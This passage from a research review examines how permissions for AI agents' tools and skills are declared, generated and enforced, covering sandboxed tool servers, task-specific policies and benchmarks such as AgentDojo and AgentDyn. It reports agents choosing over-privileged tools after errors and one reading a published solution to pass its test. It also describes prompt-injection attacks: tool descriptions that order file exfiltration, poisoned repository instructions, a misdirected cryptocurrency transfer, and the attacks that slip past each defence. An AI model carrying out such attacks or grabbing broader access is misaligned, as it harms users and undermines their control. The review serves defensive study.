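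The conditions are also only advisory, because they are part of the skill's written instructions and the agent decides whether the user's request satisfies them. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the agent overlooked a condition in a long text. The tests didn't include an attacker trying to persuade the agent that a condition was met, which is when an enforced limit would matter most.

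### What tool servers' code can reach

The closest thing tool servers have to a standard permission declaration is a set of hints that label a tool as, for instance, read-only or destructive. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counts these hints for 98,291 tools on servers in the official MCP registry. Developers had filled in the destructive hint for 65.8% of the tools, but the hint means nothing for a tool labelled read-only. Only 12.9% had a destructive hint that applied, and 3.1% were labelled destructive. The count covers only labels, so it can't show how many destructive tools lack the label.

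Other researchers have looked at the code. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, searched the source code of 2,562 tool servers for calls to four kinds of interface:

| Interface | Servers using it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

The search skipped third-party libraries, so the servers probably have wider access than it found. The counts show how much a server can do when it runs on the user's machine without a sandbox, as is typical. They don't establish Li and colleagues' conclusion that these servers frequently have excessive privileges, because the study didn't compare the calls with any declaration or task. A server that fetches web pages, for example, has to use the network.

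Data from Li and colleagues suggest that more popular servers are more likely to use system interfaces. About 45% of servers with at most ten stars on GitHub use them, compared with 68% of those with 101 to 1,000 stars and 91% of those with 1,001 to 10,000. Li and colleagues themselves report that less popular servers make more risky calls, citing 1,837 calls by servers with at most ten stars. But the totals for all levels of popularity add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so they seem to count servers instead of calls, and the percentages above treat them that way. Pandey and colleagues found a milder upward trend with popularity for skills, perhaps because people prefer add-ons that do more. Popularity is therefore a poor substitute for checking what an add-on can reach.

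*My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger survey, comes closer to measuring under-declaration. The survey catalogued 21,097 tool servers and classified 4,806 that could be started and queried. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could reach files although their tools' descriptions put them in another category, such as memory or software development. Huang and colleagues treat this only as a first screen, because there are good reasons for a memory server to write files. In further tests they confirmed 150 vulnerable cases, typically by getting a tool to return a planted credential from outside the area it should have used. Asking the user to approve each call doesn't prevent this, because approval doesn't limit which files the server's process can open.

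### Why the rates differ

These percentages look like competing estimates of one problem, but each answers a different question.

| Study | What it compared | Result | Counted over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandey and colleagues | Header and inferred capabilities | 59% understated | 770 skills that declared tools |
| Wu and colleagues | Actions and generated requests | 9.6% excessive | 68,312 skills |
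| Shi and colleagues | Description and code | 9.93% inconsistent | 19,200 tools |
| Huang and colleagues | Server category and file access | 16.4% mismatched | 4,806 servers |

The 457 understated headers are 59% of the skills that declared tools but only 7.5% of all skills with a readable header, because 5,291 of those skills declared no tools. Whether declaring none counts as under-declaration depends on what one thinks the field is for.

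The units also differ. One server can offer dozens of tools, and Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of servers had most of the inconsistent ones, so the share of affected servers could be well above or below 9.93%.

The studies also differ on which skills are at fault. If the repository skill listed every tool it used, Pandey and colleagues would count its header as accurate, but Wu and colleagues would still find the skill excessive for the user who wanted a local summary. A skill that runs one necessary shell command without listing the shell would get the opposite results. Listing the shell would improve Pandey and colleagues' figures, but the only change in the agent's behavior would be that it no longer asked the user before running the command.

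## A controlled test: manifests for tool servers enforced by a sandbox

Unenforced declarations are a poor guide to what skills and tool servers can do. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) enforced manifests by running tool servers in a sandbox that blocks everything the manifest and the user haven't allowed. They also tested whether a language model can write the manifests, which would spare developers most of the work.

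On a phone, the operating system enforces permissions. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that tool servers have no shared layer to do this, so each developer writes the authorisation checks. Some developers write none, and many servers check once and reuse the result. A server on the user's own machine usually runs under the user's account and can read whatever the user can. AgentBound adds a shared enforcement layer without changing the server's code.

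### A vocabulary from phones and desktops

An AgentBound manifest contains a short description of the server and a selection from a fixed list of 18 permissions. To compile the list, Bühler and colleagues searched the academic literature and found 16 uses of AI agents, such as tutoring and robotics. They then matched each use to Android permissions. For example, they matched retrieving web pages to `INTERNET`.

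They then compared the result with macOS's privacy controls, because most tool servers run on desktop computers. They dropped permissions that only make sense on a phone, such as access to body sensors, and merged near-duplicates such as precise and approximate location. They also added permissions for environment variables, running processes and the clipboard.

*AgentBound* calls these entries capabilities, but they are ordinary permissions, and most are broad. One covers all outgoing network connections, and another covers running any command. AgentBound relies on a second decision to narrow them.

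### Two servers that write documentation

Bühler and colleagues use the example of an agent that writes documentation for a software project. It has a file server for reading the code and saving the result, and a web server for looking up a library the code uses.

| Server | Permissions in the manifest | What the user approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File server | Read files, write files | Reading the project's folder, writing to its README file |
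| Web server | Outgoing network access | The address of the library's documentation |

AgentBound grants permissions in two stages. The manifest, which the publisher is meant to ship with the server, lists the general permissions the server may have. When the server starts, the agent has to turn each general permission into an exact one, and the user approves it in a dialog box. If the agent requests a kind of permission the manifest doesn't list, such as access to an environment variable for the file server, AgentBound stops the run.

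Users have to approve details that change, such as the folder, every time. For details that never change, such as the one address a weather server contacts, the publisher can put the exact permission in the manifest and the agent's developer can import it.

Suppose an attacker changes a tool's description so that it tells the agent to empty every file it reads and send the contents to an outside address. The model may well obey, but the file server can't write to the source files, and the web server can't connect to the attacker's address. The README file could still be emptied, because the task requires the agent to write to it.

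### The container

AgentBound runs each server in a separate Docker container, which starts with no access to the user's files. It makes the approved folders visible inside the container, as read-only if the user chose that, and passes in only the approved environment variables. It also looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites and sets a firewall to block all other network traffic.

The network limit has two likely weak points. Many websites at the same hosting company share IP addresses, so a rule that allows one site may also allow others. The container also installs the server's package before the firewall starts. Packages can run code during installation, so a malicious one might send data out then. The reported attacks don't include this case.

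Bühler and colleagues built exact limits only for files, environment variables and the network. Access to a camera or microphone is all or nothing, and finer control would need an additional trusted program. An attacker who found a flaw in Docker itself could escape the container.

The sandbox is fast enough for ordinary use. Across five servers, it added 89 to 433 milliseconds to start-up, depending on the server and the operating system. After that, reading a file, fetching a page and similar operations took on average 0.6 milliseconds longer on macOS and 0.29 milliseconds longer on Linux. These times exclude downloading and installing the server.

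AgentBound confines the servers but not the agent, so it does not restrict any file or shell tools built into the agent. Docker's *MCP gateway* documentation describes the reverse arrangement, in which the agent runs inside a sandbox while local tool servers run outside it on the user's machine. An owner who distrusts both the agent and its servers would need to confine both.

### How accurate the generated manifests were

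Bühler and colleagues took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from a directory of about 6,000, and could use 296 of them. For each server, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini read the code and documentation and drafted five manifests, with a reason for every permission. The larger GPT-5, which had access to the same code, then merged the drafts into one manifest. The researchers repeated the process with Android's permissions as the vocabulary, and the two rounds together cost $99.25, or about 17 cents per manifest.

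Merging drafts seems to reduce unnecessary permission requests. The drafts of manifests that developers later accepted had often contained extra permissions, such as screen capture, that the merged version left out. A model also has no release that might break, which is why developers add permissions just in case.

#### What developers answered

The researchers posted 96 of the manifests on the servers' GitHub pages and asked the developers to check them. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

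| Developers' response | Manifests |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted as correct and complete | 17 |
| Rejected as inaccurate | 4 |
| Still under discussion | 4 |
| No answer | 71 |

*AgentBound*'s headline figure, that 80.9% of manifests were correct without changes, is 17 out of 21 and leaves out the other 75 manifests. Counting those under discussion as not yet accepted gives 17 of 25, or 68%. Even if the developers who answered were typical, 21 verdicts would fit a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 92%. Those developers may not have been typical, and we can't tell from a reply as short as "It's accurate, thanks" how closely the developer looked.

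The developers' objections are more informative than the percentage. One developer said that the server only contacted online services and didn't need to read files. *Request*, Bühler's message to the developers of the web-scraping server FireCrawl, proposes a manifest that also includes reading files, although its description of the server mentions no use for them. Another developer wanted the server to have access only to the environment variables it uses, a limit AgentBound applies at the second stage. Others suggested separating required permissions from optional ones, so that users could run a server with less access.

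#### What the researchers found themselves

In a closer check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the 96 servers, 24 each, taking about 20 minutes per server. They compared 17 permissions per server, apparently counting reading and writing the clipboard as one. The generated manifests agreed with the handwritten ones on 787 of the 816 decisions, or 96.4% (reported as 96.5% in one passage).

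Most of these decisions are easy, which makes the agreement less impressive. Hardly any tool server needs a microphone or Bluetooth, for example. Judging by how often each permission appeared, the generated manifests contained about four permissions on average. If the 48 servers were similar, a program that always returned an empty manifest would have agreed with the researchers on roughly three-quarters of the decisions.

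The 96.4% also can't be compared with the developers' 80.9%, which counts whole manifests. By that stricter measure, the researchers' own check found that 28 of the 48 manifests (58%) matched exactly. Another 14 differed by one permission, and the worst differed by four. The gap between 58% and 80.9% suggests that some developers accepted manifests that a careful reader would have changed.

Bühler and colleagues classify 23 of the 29 differences as omissions and the other six as additions. At about four permissions per server, the generator would have omitted somewhat more than a tenth of what the servers needed. The developers reported no omissions, perhaps because an unnecessary entry is easier to notice than a missing one.

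Other figures cast some doubt on this split. The researchers report that 94% of the generated permissions were correct (precision) and that the generator found 96% of the permissions in the handwritten manifests (recall). If omissions outnumbered additions, precision should be higher than recall when all servers are pooled. The reversal might come from averaging the results server by server, or from swapped labels.

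The difference matters because AgentBound enforces its manifests, so omissions break features but additions don't. The researchers didn't report running the 296 servers on ordinary tasks under their generated manifests, so it is unclear how many would have stopped working properly. The generator ignored third-party library files, which could have caused some omissions. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-5, but the manifests they generate would still need to be tested on ordinary tasks.

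#### Whether the vocabulary is complete

Bühler and colleagues conclude that their list of permissions covers everything that real tool servers need, but acknowledge that it may not be exhaustive. The acknowledgement fits the evidence better, because the generator had to reject any permission that wasn't on the list, and the two researchers worked from the same list when they wrote their manifests.

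The round with Android's vocabulary was a better check. For a few servers, it produced permissions that AgentBound's list lacks, such as reading text messages. These servers control a phone connected to the computer through a debugging program, so AgentBound's permission to run commands covers what they do. The list is complete in this case only because that permission is so broad.

### Which attacks the sandbox stopped

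The researchers first wrote a server to steal a login key. Without the sandbox, it succeeded. When they blocked only the network, the server read the key but couldn't send it anywhere. In the full sandbox, it couldn't read the key.

They then ran 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections:

| Category of attack | Blocked | Not blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious or faulty server code | 4 | 2 |
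| Prompt injection | 1 | 2 |
| Instructions hidden in a tool's description | 2 | 0 |
| Description changed after the user has come to trust the tool | 1 | 0 |
| Description that alters how the agent uses another server | 0 | 1 |
| Several methods combined | partly | partly |

An attack's category is a poor predictor of whether the sandbox stopped it. The sandbox stopped attacks that tried to reach a file, address or command outside the grant, whether the attacker had tampered with the server's code or deceived the model. For example, changing a tool's description after the third use didn't help the attacker, because the container's limits don't depend on the description.

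Five attacks succeeded because they needed no permissions beyond those granted. In one, the description of a server for telling the time made the agent send cryptocurrency to the wrong recipient through a second server, which made a permitted call to a permitted address. Another exploited a flaw in how a server queried its database, which the server had to reach to do its job. Two manipulated only the model, and the last exploited a flaw in a server's code that didn't involve files, the network or other system resources.

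*From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) describes a similar limit after tests that included live models and third-party tool servers. Even a separate grant for every call couldn't detect sensitive content that the agent sent as an ordinary argument to an authorised destination. A check on the arguments, like ScopeGate's list of approved account numbers, might have stopped the cryptocurrency transfer, but a container has no information about which recipient the user intended.

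Bühler and colleagues conclude that the sandbox stopped every attack on system resources that exceeded the permissions granted. This is close to true by definition, since the sandbox exists to block such access. The tests confirm that the container works as designed on these servers, but 15 servers are too few to estimate how many real attacks it would stop, especially since ten came from a collection built for security training.

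The conditions were also favourable. The researchers wrote the manifests by hand for 11 of the 15 servers, and a tester approved the exact permissions. The generator produced the other four manifests from the original, harmless versions of those servers. The tests therefore resemble an attack on an honest server whose manifest was already correct.

A dishonest publisher is harder to stop. If publishers ship the manifests, as Bühler and colleagues intend, the publisher of a fake weather server can declare permission to read files and give a plausible reason, such as loading saved locations. The attack then stays within the declared permissions, and only the user's choice of folder limits the damage. A marketplace could generate the manifest itself, but the researchers didn't test this on code written to mislead the generator.

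### How much depends on the second decision

The generator gave 83% of the 296 servers permission to make outgoing connections and 74% permission to read files, so at least 57% had both. For those servers, the manifest by itself would allow the theft of any file the user can read, and nearly all the protection comes from the exact folders and addresses the user approves. The tester chose these well, but ordinary users may not.

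Some permissions are easy to choose, such as access to a project's folder or to the single address of a weather service, but others have no good option. A server for fetching web pages is useful because it can open pages that nobody listed beforehand. If the library's documentation links to another site, the user has to approve that site too or allow the whole internet. Permission to run commands is also hard to narrow in a dialog box, although a command inside the container can still reach only the folders and addresses the user has approved.

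Permission to connect to one exact address can still allow too much. In the issue-summary example, a GitHub tool server running on the user's machine would need a token and a connection to GitHub. Reading an issue and publishing private code both use that connection, so the container can't block one and allow the other. With the old, broad token, the attack that Invariant Labs reported would probably still work, and AgentBound neither issues nor checks narrower tokens. GitHub can also run the server on its own machines, in which case the user can't put it in a container.

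Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* that a sandbox around a whole server applies one fixed policy, which is hard to adapt to what the user wants at the moment. In their example, a user asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project. The file contains a secret key, so publishing the project exposes the key. They observed Claude 4.5 Haiku making this mistake. A policy that cut off the network would prevent the leak, but it would also block the publication the user asked for, and they expect users to switch such policies off quickly.

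AgentBound's policy is somewhat more flexible, because the user can approve different folders and addresses for each run. But the same approvals apply to every tool on the server until the run ends. Adam and colleagues propose putting smaller sandboxes inside each tool, around each operation that uses files or the network, and sending new limits with every call. The same file server could then write only to the README file in one call and only to a test folder in the next.

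This would be closer to least privilege, but developers would have to modify their tools, whereas AgentBound runs existing servers unchanged. A program would also have to analyse each tool's code to confirm that the developer had used the small sandboxes wherever needed. Adam and colleagues have tried the method on one real server. They assume a suitable policy already exists, but the user, the application or another language model would have to supply it.

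## Experiments: permission lists written for a single task

Adam and colleagues leave open who supplies the policy for each call. For a general-purpose agent, a language model will usually write it, because people don't want to write a new permission list for every request. The model then has to choose a list that is short but sufficient, and the agent has to do its work with only those permissions.

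### Predicting what a task needs

AuthBench, the benchmark in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan and colleagues, 2026), tests the first step directly. For each of its 120 command-line tasks, a model receives the instruction and the environment, then writes a policy that specifies which files the agent may read, write or execute. Human reviewers checked the correct permissions for each task, and programs test whether the agent can complete the task under the policy and whether an attack can succeed under it.

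Frontier models often left out access that the task required while granting access that it didn't, some of it sensitive. A policy for running a test suite might omit a settings file that the tests load but include a folder of login keys. Telling a model to be stricter would remove the keys but could make the omissions worse. Giving the models more time to reason didn't help either. Each model became more consistent in its own kind of mistake, with some writing policies that were too broad and others too tight.

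Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need, then checks whether each entry is justified and whether it is sensitive. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, found the same pair of errors in office work. The dataset contains 600 task descriptions for an invented company, each labelled with the permissions it needs out of a possible 15. Two models predicted the permissions for 100 of these tasks from the description alone:

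| Model | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks missing a needed permission |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-large, a small model trained on the other 500 tasks | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |

Noyan could reduce unneeded permissions by requiring the model to be more confident before it granted one, but more tasks then went without a permission they needed. At RoBERTa's strictest setting, 27% of tasks lacked a needed permission. At its loosest, 16% did, but unneeded permissions, weighted by risk, more than doubled. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for enforcement should leave fewer than 10% of tasks short of a permission and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met that standard at any setting.

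The unneeded grants are also easier for an owner to correct than the omissions. Three permissions accounted for 58% of RoBERTa's unneeded grants, so a few special rules could remove many of them. The omissions were spread almost evenly over twelve permissions, so no permission is an obvious one to fix first.

Even these imperfect lists removed a lot of unneeded access. Compared with granting all 15 permissions, a fixed limit for each department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted total, and adding predictions for each task raised this to 84.4%. These figures overstate the benefit because they count permissions removed by mistake, but the difference between department lists and task lists is still large.

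Noyan also tried banning dangerous combinations of permissions before the task began. With the prediction step switched off, the bans removed only 11.5% to 13.6% of the access in three departments and blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such bans have to be enforced while the task is running.

### Choosing the narrower tool

Other experiments give an agent both narrow and broad tools and record which it uses. Choosing a tool is different from writing a manifest, but a model that chooses the broad tool would presumably also list it in a manifest.

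*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios. Six of the 11 models tested often chose an unnecessarily powerful tool. Each scenario has six tools that can each do the whole job, but three have more privilege than the job needs. For example, to answer a question about a calendar, the agent could use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that opens the entire workspace, including email and files. The simulation makes calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary errors, such as a dropped connection. The agent can then retry, use another narrow tool or switch to a broad one.

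Qwen3-8B used a broad tool in 64.9% of scenarios while an untried narrow one was still available, and LLaMA-3.1-8B did so in 55.9%. MiniMax-M2.7, Grok 4.1 Fast, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek-v3.2 were also above 30%. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were between 10% and 30%, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%.

Errors made the choices much worse. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only five scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. This supports having the model write a task manifest before the run, when it hasn't met any errors. The list it writes may be closer to its first choices, which for GPT-5.2 were wrong in under 1% of scenarios. If a gateway then enforced that list, the agent couldn't respond to errors by switching to a broad tool that wasn't on it.

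Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably teach it to avoid unnecessarily broad tools. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful requests far more often, but its use of unnecessarily broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues got better results by training models specifically to prefer the narrow tool. Qwen3-8B's use of unnecessarily broad tools fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change on general tests.

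In the *FORTIS* benchmark (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), narrower tools are usually less convenient because they require more details, such as the exact folder. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management. Its skills and tools have five levels of privilege, which the model doesn't see. In the first test, the model picks one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests, and the prompt includes no instruction to keep privilege low. In the second, which has 1,543 requests, the model reads the full instructions for an assigned skill and picks tools from a list of 56 to 62.

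All ten models failed often. In the first test, failure rates ran from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4, almost always because the model chose a skill with too much privilege. In the second, they ran from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4. The other models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In the second test, an answer fails if it includes any tool outside the reference set, even a harmless one, or if it names no usable tools. Some tasks have more than one smallest set, as Xu found for Microsoft's permissions, and an answer that listed a different one from the reference would fail too. An answer that only leaves out needed tools doesn't count as a failure, although an agent restricted to the tools it lists would be safe but unable to finish the task. For Claude Opus 4.7, 26.1% of answers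 matched exactly and 47.4% failed, so the remaining 26.5% were incomplete. Across the ten models, the incomplete share was between 17% and 29%.

FORTIS mostly shows what models do when nobody mentions privilege. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested how much mentioning privilege helps by running the ToolPrivBench scenarios on eight models, with and without labels showing each tool's privilege and cost. The labels reduced the use of broad tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not reduce it. On most models, though, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a broad tool until the agent had tried the standard ones.

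Labels combined with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, a model completed 51.1% of scenarios without a broad tool, up from 18.8%. This somewhat supports elastic least privilege, which relies on agents responding to how much of a budget their access uses, although a label is a much weaker constraint than a budget that runs out.

### Checking a list by removing entries

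Removing a permission and rerunning the task is a more reliable way to find out whether the task needs it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the repository instruction files that coding agents read, which an attacker may have altered.

In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function. The repository's instructions also tell the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer before it finishes. Aletheia works in four steps:

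1. A language model turns the instructions into separate permissions. The upload needs three, for reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the outside computer.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that allows all three.
3. The agent does it again from the same starting point, once for each permission, with that permission removed.
4. The same tests check the result of every run. If the renamed function works both with and without a permission, the task didn't need it, and Aletheia flags the instructions as suspicious.

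Removing an entry proves nothing if another entry, such as permission for the whole folder containing the archive, still allows the same access. Aletheia therefore first checks that the restricted sandbox allows less access.

It flagged all 314 malicious instruction files in the test and wrongly flagged three of 85 harmless ones. On average, each file took 44 seconds and cost 22 cents. The malicious files suited the method because their hidden requests had nothing to do with the coding task. If an attacker asked only for access that the task also needed, there would be no extra permissions to remove.

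One successful run without a permission shows that the agent can manage without it, but a failed run doesn't prove that the agent needs it, because the failure may be due to chance. As with SkillScope's similar test for skills, removing one entry at a time can also make two permissions both look unnecessary when either can replace the other. The method also needs tests written independently of the instructions. It would suit a manifest for a nightly build, but not one for a single request, because the agent has already done the work by the time the comparison ends.

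Results from repeated runs can also become training material, but a record of what an agent opened doesn't show what it needed. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) gets those needs from agent skills, whose instructions often state the tools and files for each step. A model turned skills into practice tasks with written procedures, and an agent carried out the tasks by giving helper agents limited access. After a second check, 2,871 of the 4,413 runs remained as training examples, with the procedures removed.

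The training improved Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a separate test of managing helpers. Precision rose from 59.9% to 73.3% for tool permissions and from 35.4% to 59.5% for file permissions. Precision doesn't count needed permissions that are missing, so a model could raise it by granting very few. But the share of tasks completed also rose, from 45.0% to 56.6%, which suggests that the model was choosing permissions better, not just granting fewer.

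### AgentDojo and the two things to measure

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is the most common test of how enforcement affects attacks and useful work. It has 97 tasks in simulated versions of an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel-booking service and a bank. Each setting has 11 to 28 tools, and most tasks take five turns or fewer.

The attacker places instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Researchers pair each user task with the attacker's goals for that setting, which gives 949 pairs in recent versions of the benchmark. They record how many user tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. A gateway that refused every call would block every attack, so the attacker's success rate means little without the two task-completion figures.

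Progent uses a language model to turn the user's request into rules for each task. A rule permits or forbids a tool and can limit its arguments, and software outside the agent checks every call. Progent can tighten the rules automatically during a run, but only the user can approve loosening them. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. How much work the agent still finishes under these rules depends on the tasks and the model.

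### Plain lists and lists with conditions

The best evidence on the simplest kind of task manifest, a list of tool names, comes from a study that used it as a baseline its own system was meant to beat. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared no policy, a plain list of tools that a model wrote for each task, and a more detailed policy from the paper's own system, also called Sapien. The experiments used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and in each run the same model wrote the policy and did the task.

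In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A plain permission list has to include a tool for reading transactions and one for sending money, which lets the agent send any amount to anyone. Sapien's policy makes the agent read the transactions first and permits a payment only if the recipient and amount match one of last week's transactions. The model that writes the policy is given the user's request and the tools' documentation, but nothing an attacker could have altered.

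Both arrangements had little effect on how many AgentDojo tasks the agents completed. Agents with a plain list completed at most two fewer of the 97 tasks than agents with no policy, and agents with a Sapien policy completed one to five fewer.

Tiffany and colleagues also used Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks take dozens of turns and involve 32 applications with over 600 tools. Because of the cost, they ran all the tasks only with Gemini 3.8 Flash, where agents using Sapien came within 4% of the success rate without a policy. On 20 tasks run with all four models, agents succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without, a difference that could easily be chance.

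This is a strong result for permissions written in advance, but the comparison doesn't include what an agent loses when it has to give up a general-purpose tool. The researchers took away every agent's tool for running any Python program, even for agents with no policy, and required Sapien's policies to limit which shell commands an agent could run.

Plain lists did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon with three of the models and equally well with Claude Opus 5. A stricter policy can let the agent do more work because a plain list has to allow or forbid a tool for the whole task. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The plain list left out the tool for sending email because of the risk of leaks, and the agent failed when an item called for a reply. Sapien could include the tool because its policy allowed a reply only to the person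 who had sent the to-do list.

#### How much an attacker could still do

Most studies plant an instruction and see whether the model follows it, so their results depend on both the policy's strength and the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any series of calls that would reach the attacker's goal. The table gives the share of goals each kind of policy ruled out, as a range over the four models.

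| Test | Plain list of tools | Sapien |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, 949 cases per model | 82.7% to 86.8% | 93.2% to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon subset, 40 cases per model | 22.5% to 35.0% | 62.5% to 85.0% |

The plain list did well on AgentDojo because the attacks there often require a tool that the user's task doesn't. For Toolathlon, the researchers wrote attacks that use the task's own tools and data, such as one that changes a rejected job candidate's result to a strong recommendation. Omitting unneeded tools doesn't prevent these attacks. An attacker who can guess the agent's task, as someone who files an issue in a repository usually can, would choose this kind of attack.

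Over 80% of the attacks that Sapien's policies still allowed depended on the meaning of text, mostly the contents of a file or message that the agent was supposed to write. For these attacks, a more detailed policy has the same limit as a simple one.

Policies also take time to write. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took about two-thirds of the total time.

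### Where the losses are larger

In AgentDojo, users mostly state what they want done and to whom. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with 60 tasks, is less predictable because the agent often has to find the right target in outside material, and sometimes has to follow legitimate instructions there while ignoring malicious ones.

In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested their own system and several others on it. ActGov starts with a limit on the tools and resources for the current task and adds general rules, such as a ban on outgoing network actions that derive from injected content. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules over ten rounds using example tasks and attacks, a program checked them for contradictions and gaps, and people reviewed them. During a run, a language model fills in a fixed form about each call, for example whether an argument came from an untrusted source, and the rules determine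 from the form whether the call is allowed.

| Agent's model | Harmless tasks completed without a defence | With ActGov | With Progent | Successful attacks without a defence | With ActGov |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-flash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.150 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.650 | 0.617 | 0.200 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.467 | 0.433 | 0.033 | 0.111 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.767 | 0.600 | 0.217 | 0.086 | 0.007 |

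ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent also finished fewer tasks with some models. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, it finished 36 tasks instead of 46, a drop of about a fifth (from 0.767 to 0.600). With the other three models, the loss ranged from zero to two tasks.

These results may overstate how well ActGov works. Zhang and colleagues divided the pairs of user task and attack between training and testing, and the AgentDyn scores correspond to fractions of all 60 user tasks, so GPT-5.5 probably drafted the rules using some of the tasks on which they were later tested. When the researchers used rules developed on AgentDojo instead, DeepSeek-v4-pro completed only six of the 60 AgentDyn tasks (0.100). No attack succeeded, but an agent that does so little gives an attacker few opportunities. With rules developed on AgentDyn, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell to 0.224, from 0.878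 without a defence.

Progent's results in the same study varied widely with the kind of task. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDojo, it reduced the task completion rate only from 0.878 to 0.816 and the attack success rate from 0.061 to 0.008. On AgentDyn, the same model completed almost three-quarters fewer tasks with Progent than without it. Two other systems, CaMeL and ACE, fix a plan before the agent acts on what it reads, and completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with any model. Competitors ran these tests and had to adapt CaMeL to the benchmark, so the three systems' own developers might get better results. It is still plausible that a plan made in advance fails when the task depends on information the agent has yet to find.

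### A list written too early

Some policies in the Sapien experiments failed even though they were reasonable readings of the requests, because the model had written them before anyone had seen the names, records and errors that the agent would meet. In one case, the user asked about the "London Luxury Hotel", so the policy required that name, but the database called it "London Luxury". In another, the user wanted to change a standing order for rent, which the bank had stored as a one-time payment, and the check rejected the change as not matching the request. Other policies left out a lookup tool.

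A more capable model might have anticipated a shortened hotel name, but not a tool that turned out to be broken. As with the failing build, the writer can guard against such surprises only by broadening the list.

A wrong entry matters less when the agent has another way to do the task. Sapien shows the agent its policy and explains each refusal. On Toolathlon, the agent got past 84% of refusals within one more attempt. On AgentDojo, the agent made an allowed call after only 17 of 54 refusals, because the policy had usually blocked the final action, such as updating a payment, which had no substitute.

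Agents don't always get such explanations. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran 12 coding agents in an environment with fixed security restrictions without telling them about the restrictions, as might happen to an agent on a locked-down company computer. The effect on the agents' success and costs varied from model to model.

Sapien partly addresses this problem by writing some of the list later. If a user asks the agent to do the tasks on a particular web page, the first policy allows it only to open that page. Once the page loads, the policy-writing model reads it and adds permissions for the tasks it lists. These permissions can be narrow because the model no longer has to guess. But anyone who can edit the page can now influence the agent's permissions. Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user chose to delegate to the page, but their security test counted every attack that used this route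 as a success.

A list of network addresses can also be too broad if it includes a site and too narrow if it leaves the site out, as happened with GitHub in AgentBound's sandbox. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes a test environment for coding agents in which an agent can use a permitted site to read a published solution. Checking individual requests, as ceLLMate does for browser agents, would reduce the problem, but the gateway would then have to inspect encrypted traffic.

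### Blocked attacks against finished work

Whether a task manifest is worth using depends on how many attacks it prevents, how many tasks it causes to fail, and how serious those attacks and failures are. In the AgentDyn runs that included an attack, ActGov reduced successful attacks on DeepSeek-v4-pro from 8.6% to 0.7% and completed user tasks from 72.9% to 51.1%. It therefore prevented about eight attacks per hundred runs, but about 22 fewer tasks were completed. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the attacks would have emptied a bank account and the failed tasks were summaries that the user can request again, but not if the agent can do little damage.

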